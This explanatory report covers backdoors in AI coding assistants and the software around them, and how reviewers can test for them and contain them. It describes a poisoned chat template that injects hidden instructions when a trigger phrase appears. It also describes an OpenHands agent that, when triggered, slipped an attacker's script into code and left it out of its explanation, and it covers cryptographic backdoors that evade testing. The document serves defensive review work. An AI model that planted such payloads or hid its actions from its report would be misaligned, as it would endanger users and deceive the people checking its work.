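Two widely reported incidents in 2026 involved alleged or actual backdoors in the software around a coding model rather than in the model itself. The first began on July 8 with a warning from China's National Vulnerability Database, which is affiliated with the industry ministry. The database said that Anthropic's Claude Code contained a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identifiers to the company's servers without their consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. The warning covered versions released between April and late June.

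Anthropic told the news agency AFP that the hidden code in Claude Code checked a device's time zone and whether requests passed through a domain linked to an unsupported region or a known problematic entity (AFP, *China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool*, 2026). The company called the code a measure against abuse, and had already confirmed that it was meant to stop others from copying its models by training on their answers. Chow (2026), in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*, reports that Anthropic also said people in China were never authorised to use the product. By then Anthropic had removed the tracker, which it described as an "experiment", according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic and China Clash Over Reported Security Risks in Claude Code*.

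The two sides disagree mainly about purpose and disclosure. A Global Times editorial, republished by People's Daily as *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026), asks why Anthropic hid the code if it only wanted to prevent abuse. The question is fair, but the editorial also uses the case to promote Chinese models. The tracker was part of the program that runs on the user's computer, so it was not a model backdoor under the definition used here. A developer discovered it by taking that program apart, which would not have revealed a rule in the model's weights.

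In the second incident, on October 29, an attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace of Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. The copies contained code meant to give the attacker lasting remote access to the user's machine. They were available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. On most machines, the remote login would have failed because of errors in the malicious code and missing administrator rights.

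The attacker started with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, one of its suppliers (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). The key opened shared storage containing more credentials, which the attacker used to reach Cursor's internal systems and then the marketplace. Anthropic's systems and its official extension were not compromised.

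Reading the generated code would not have exposed this attack, because the altered extension could have delivered normal answers from an untouched model. Comparing the extension's file with the fingerprints Cursor published would have identified it immediately. No such fingerprint exists for a backdoor in unfamiliar model weights. A matching checksum shows only that a user received the file the publisher released, which may itself contain a backdoor.

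Neither the two incidents nor the findings about DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder confirm a backdoor in the weights of a deployed coding assistant. Semgrep said in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning, but its statement covered only widely used open models.

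## Designing a review that reaches conversation-dependent behaviour

A review should begin with any text a person can read, because a hidden condition in plain text may take minutes to find, while the same condition in the weights may take thousands of tests. The next step is to test the model's behaviour in conversations as long as those it will have in use. Neither step can prove that the model has no backdoor, so the reviewer also has to limit the damage a missed one could do. Nobody appears to have tried this whole sequence on a coding model with a conversational trigger. The evidence for its parts comes from chat models, single requests and agent runs.

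### Reading before testing

The reviewer first needs to know where the model files came from. Developers of open models usually publish full-precision weights, and volunteers convert these into the smaller files that most people run. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, the most common format for these conversions. No signature links such a file to the original release. An organisation can avoid this problem by converting the publisher's weights itself. Recording a checksum for every checkpoint and adapter at least lets it establish later which files were in use. An organisation that fine-tunes its own models should also read its training code, because Lu and colleagues planted their turn trigger through the loss function.

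A GGUF file also contains a chat template, which is a program that runs at every request. Fogel and colleagues altered only this program. If T(m) is the text that the original template makes from a conversation m, the altered version produces

T′(m) = hidden instruction + T(m), if the latest user message contains the trigger phrase

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The weights stay clean, so this is not a backdoor in the sense used here, but the user sees the same effect. Across 18 open models, the trigger lowered accuracy on simple factual questions from about 90% to 15%. Without the trigger, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average.

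The coding test used OpenHands, an open-source platform for software agents. The trigger was an ordinary request to make an application ready for production. The agent did the work but also added a line that made each visitor's browser load a script from the attacker, and it did not mention the line in its explanation. Fogel and colleagues ran five trials with the trigger phrase and five without it, which was enough to demonstrate the attack but too few to measure its success rate.

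Behavioural tests are a poor way to find a poisoned template, because without the trigger phrase the model receives exactly the text it would have received from the original template. Hugging Face's security scans also raised no flags on a poisoned file, since they check for malware and unsafe file formats. Reading the template is much more effective. The hidden block took fewer than ten lines, which a line-by-line comparison with the publisher's template would reveal. Fogel and colleagues object that many organisations customise their templates for good reasons, so a hub that flagged every difference would raise too many false alarms. However, a reviewer with only one checkpoint to examine can read every changed line, or discard the bundled template and use the publisher's.

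Hubs could do more to check templates. The 1.8 million files contain only 3,130 distinct templates, which one person could read in about 520 hours at ten minutes each. Fogel and colleagues also propose an automatic scan for templates that test a user's message for a fixed string and then insert new instructions. This scan would have caught both poisoned files they checked, though an attacker who expects it can disguise the pattern.

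The template processes the whole list of messages, so its condition could also be a turn number. A tester who sent only single requests would never meet that condition, but someone reading the template's code would see it.

*BadTemplate* puts its instruction into the system prompt of every conversation and leaves the model to apply the condition, so a reviewer could find the instruction by printing the finished text of any one conversation. In Fogel and colleagues' design, the printed text looks normal until the trigger appears, so the reviewer has to read the template itself.

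Custom instructions need the same attention. Services such as OpenAI's GPTs let developers specialise a general model by writing standing instructions, which users usually cannot see. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the instructions from several earlier attacks and asked whether each contained a backdoor. It caught every rule that named its trigger and result, missed 20% of the cases from two attacks on step-by-step reasoning, and raised no false alarms on clean instructions. These figures come from sentiment and arithmetic tasks and probably rest on very few instructions, each tested five times. More carefully disguised instructions can pass such an audit.

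Chen and colleagues also questioned the customised assistants directly, and the answers disclosed every explicit rule but only 60% of the others. Questioning worked less well on the fine-tuned models of Betley and colleagues, none of which could identify its trigger. This is probably because a custom instruction is in the model's input, whereas a trained rule exists only in its weights.

### One change at a time

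In a paired test, the reviewer makes the same coding request twice and changes one feature of the conversation. Each type of change is suited to detecting certain triggers, but it can also alter the code for an innocent reason, which the reviewer must rule out.

| First run | Second run | Trigger it can expose | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | Same request after eight or more unrelated turns | Turn number or length | Ordinary decline in long conversations |
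| Suspect's own earlier replies | Replies rewritten by a clean model | Word in the model's answer | The new replies contain better code to copy |
| All user messages | One message and its reply removed | Parts in several messages | The message contained a requirement |
| Original order | Messages reordered | Parts that must come in order or close together | The conversation makes less sense |
| Bundled template | Publisher's template | Condition in the template | A formatting error |
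| Publisher's template | Heavily rewritten template | Turn number read from role markers | General loss of ability |
| Real repository name and path | Invented name and path | Project or company | The model knows the project's conventions |
| Full harness | Another harness or a shorter tool list | A tool, or text that one harness fetches | The agent opens different files |

Adding one feature at a time to a fresh request would miss a backdoor that requires several conditions at once, such as the late turn and the word "cf" in one of Lu and colleagues' designs. If the reviewer starts from a session that meets every condition, removing any one of them switches the payload off. Full sessions from real projects are therefore a better starting point than short invented ones, and they are the only practical way to include features that nobody thought to list.

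Fogel and colleagues provide a good model for the controls. They tested every combination of clean or altered template with trigger present or absent, using 500 inputs for each in the main experiment. A reviewer of weights can do the same with the suspect and a clean reference model, each in a fresh and a long conversation. The quantity of interest is the suspect's extra rise:

extra rise = (suspect, long − suspect, fresh) − (reference, long − reference, fresh)

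Reviewers must give the reference model the same requests at the same point in the conversation as the suspect model, to allow for the ordinary decline that MT-Sec measured in clean models. If the share of vulnerable answers rises from 20% in fresh conversations to 30% at turn nine for the reference model, and from 20% to 40% for the suspect model, the suspect model's extra rise is ten percentage points.

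When no clean original exists, as with a vendor's first release, the reviewer can compare neighbouring turns. Ordinary decline should be gradual, whereas a turn trigger should produce a jump. This evidence is weaker because other models decline at different rates and a length trigger can also take effect gradually.

### What 9,000 replies buy

Suppose the reviewer can check 9,000 replies. That is enough for 1,000 nine-turn conversations, each with one reply at the ninth turn. If none of those 1,000 ninth-turn replies contains an easily recognised payload, the rule of three puts the payload's rate at that turn below about 0.3%. If the reviewer instead used all 9,000 replies on single requests and found no payload, the rate at the first turn would be below about 0.03%, but the rate at the ninth would remain unknown.

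Long conversations need more computation than separate requests. Unless the model reuses earlier computation, it processes all the previous turns again at each new turn, so a nine-turn conversation requires processing 45 turns, compared with nine for nine separate requests.

If the payload is obvious, the review should use a few long conversations. Ten conversations of 50 turns require only 500 replies and cover every turn number up to 50. If the backdoor fires in 98% of triggered cases, as Lu and colleagues' did, even one of these conversations would probably expose it. Each user message should contain a request that gives the payload a chance to appear.

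Vulnerable code needs many more answers, because clean models write it too. To compare two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 20% and 30%, the result is

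n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

With 290 answers in each group, the reviewer would expect 58 vulnerable answers in fresh conversations and 87 in long ones. With 30 in each group, the reviewer would expect 6 and 9, and the test would detect the difference only about one time in seven.

Using the same requests in both groups can reduce the number of samples needed. Some requests produce vulnerable code almost every time and others almost never do, so a paired analysis counts only the requests whose outcome changes between groups. If 15% change from secure to vulnerable and 5% change the other way, the rates still differ by ten points, but about 155 pairs are enough to detect the difference.

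Adding the reference model again raises the number of answers needed, because four measured rates contain more noise than two. Detecting the ten-point extra rise in the example above, where the suspect reaches 40% and the reference 30%, takes about 600 answers in each of the four groups. Generating every conversation in full would take 12,000 replies, which is over budget, but borrowed histories reduce that to 2,400. The remaining 6,600 replies are enough for 733 nine-turn conversations in which the suspect writes all its own replies. A search for answer-side triggers may need such conversations. If the two models are equally secure in fresh conversations, comparing only their late answers takes about 350 from each.

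Running many kinds of test also raises the risk of a false alarm. Eight independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one. Dividing the 5% among the comparisons removes this added risk, but raises the number of answers needed to distinguish a 20% rate from a 30% rate from 290 to about 470 per group. Treating the first round as a search and repeating only the suspicious comparisons on new requests requires less testing.

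### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

More tests do not always help. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test. They studied classifiers, such as a model that approves or rejects loans. An attacker with a secret key can flip the model's decision on any application by changing the application very slightly.

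Their more general result concerns a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks the input for a hidden valid signature and changes its answer if there is one. To find even one input on which the altered and original models differ, the tester would have to forge a signature. This works for any classifier, and the principle also applies to a hosted coding assistant, whose operator could put such a check in front of the model.

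The other result holds even when the tester has the full weights and training data, but it applies only to two simple kinds of network with randomly drawn features. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this setting gives the attacker a known random distribution to imitate and avoids the interactions between layers in a deep network. A language model has many layers, all of them trained.

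Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) later extended the result to deep networks and, in theory, to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. Their proof assumes that honest developers also scramble their models with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works but is still impractical. They call their constructions purely theoretical.

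The backdoor in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) needs no obfuscation, and even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the altered networks from unaltered ones. However, the first layer must be a fixed random matrix, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. An ordinary language model does not meet these conditions. The backdoor also has a different effect, letting its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. Bogdanov and colleagues add that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can produce stronger manipulated inputs than the key's owner.

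None of these proofs covers a trigger that users can set off by accident, such as the ninth turn, which every long conversation reaches. A signature trigger stays hidden because almost no input contains a valid signature. The cryptographic designs suit an attacker who can supply a signed string, for instance in a file that a coding agent will open.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that if an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning training data, a defender with similar data can learn to detect it. The attacker trains the model on examples marked as triggered or untriggered. If the attack works, the model produces the payload on new triggered inputs and not on others, so it has learned to recognise the trigger. A defender with as many marked examples could repeat the training and get a detector that recognises the trigger equally well. If the trigger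 rule is too hard to learn from examples, both the detector and the attack fail.

Kaneko tested this on single messages with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. One secret rule depended on a single number in a list of 16, and another combined all 16 using secret weights.

| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
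| All 16 numbers mixed | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

Guessing gives 50%. In the second case the models had memorised many of their training examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

Another experiment used triggers made of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the same message. These resemble distributed triggers, except that the strings are not spread across turns. When given correctly marked examples, the defender needed about as many as the attacker did. When the defender had to find the triggered inputs with an existing search method, the results were just as good for one or two strings and somewhat worse for three to eight. With ten strings, most attempts failed. The search was also given the payload to look for.

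The theorem therefore helps most after an incident, when logs contain triggered conversations. A reviewer cannot use it to determine whether an unfamiliar checkpoint has a backdoor, and it does not cover rules that someone writes directly into the weights. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues have built cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights in this way.

Two other lines of work avoid inspecting the model as a whole. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) prove that a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives if the function is easy to learn from examples and the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Under cryptographic assumptions, recognising the trigger is impossible for general programs of moderate size.

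*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how to remove backdoors without looking for them. One example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks for x + u and y − u, and then asks for the sum of the two results. The program never receives x and y together, so a backdoor triggered by that pair cannot activate. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely. The proofs cover only tasks with a simple mathematical structure, and no comparable method exists for a request to write a database function.

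### Limiting the damage of a missed backdoor

A clean review therefore leaves some risk that the harness and the development process have to contain. The main official guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would rule out giving a coding agent write access to an important product's code, which many companies already do.

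Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its current task needs. An agent that repairs a failing test needs the source files and a way to run the test, but not the keys to the production servers. The guidance also warns against checking permissions only at start-up. This matters for conversational triggers because an agent that has behaved well for eight turns still has all the access it received in the first. The harness should check permissions again before each sensitive action.

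A sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the user's other files and little or no network access, would block many of the payloads in *Kerkoporta*, such as remote control of the user's machine. It does not protect against a vulnerability in the finished code, because that code is used outside the sandbox. In the OpenHands experiment, for example, the script ran later, in the browsers of people who visited the application.

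In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended live monitoring, alerts, a way to halt the agent, and logs of actions and outcomes. Those logs are not enough for conversational triggers, because replaying a suspicious answer requires the exact text the model received, after the template and any compaction were applied, along with the tool list, the template version and the model's checksum. Logs with this detail will contain source code and sometimes passwords, so they need their own protection. They would also supply the triggered examples that Kaneko's method requires.

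An organisation can also limit sessions to the depth it has tested. If the review covered conversations of up to 20 turns, the harness can start a new session after the twentieth turn, so a trigger set at turn 30 will never fire. A similar limit on tokens would help against length triggers. The new session should start from the code and a short note written by the programmer, because a summary written by the model could carry over the words of a distributed or answer-side trigger.

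The last safeguard is independent review of every change before it reaches users. The reviewer should read the changed code itself, because nothing in the OpenHands agent's explanation indicated that it had added a script. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of planted flaws will together miss 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% if they are copies of the same model and overlook the same flaws. At least one reviewer should therefore be a person or a model from another family, and the review should include security tests that the coding agent cannot edit.

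NIST is preparing sets of security controls for AI systems and plans separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that official Australian advice recommends increasing an agent's autonomy only as confidence in it grows. For a coding agent, that confidence should come from sessions as long as the ones it will run unsupervised.
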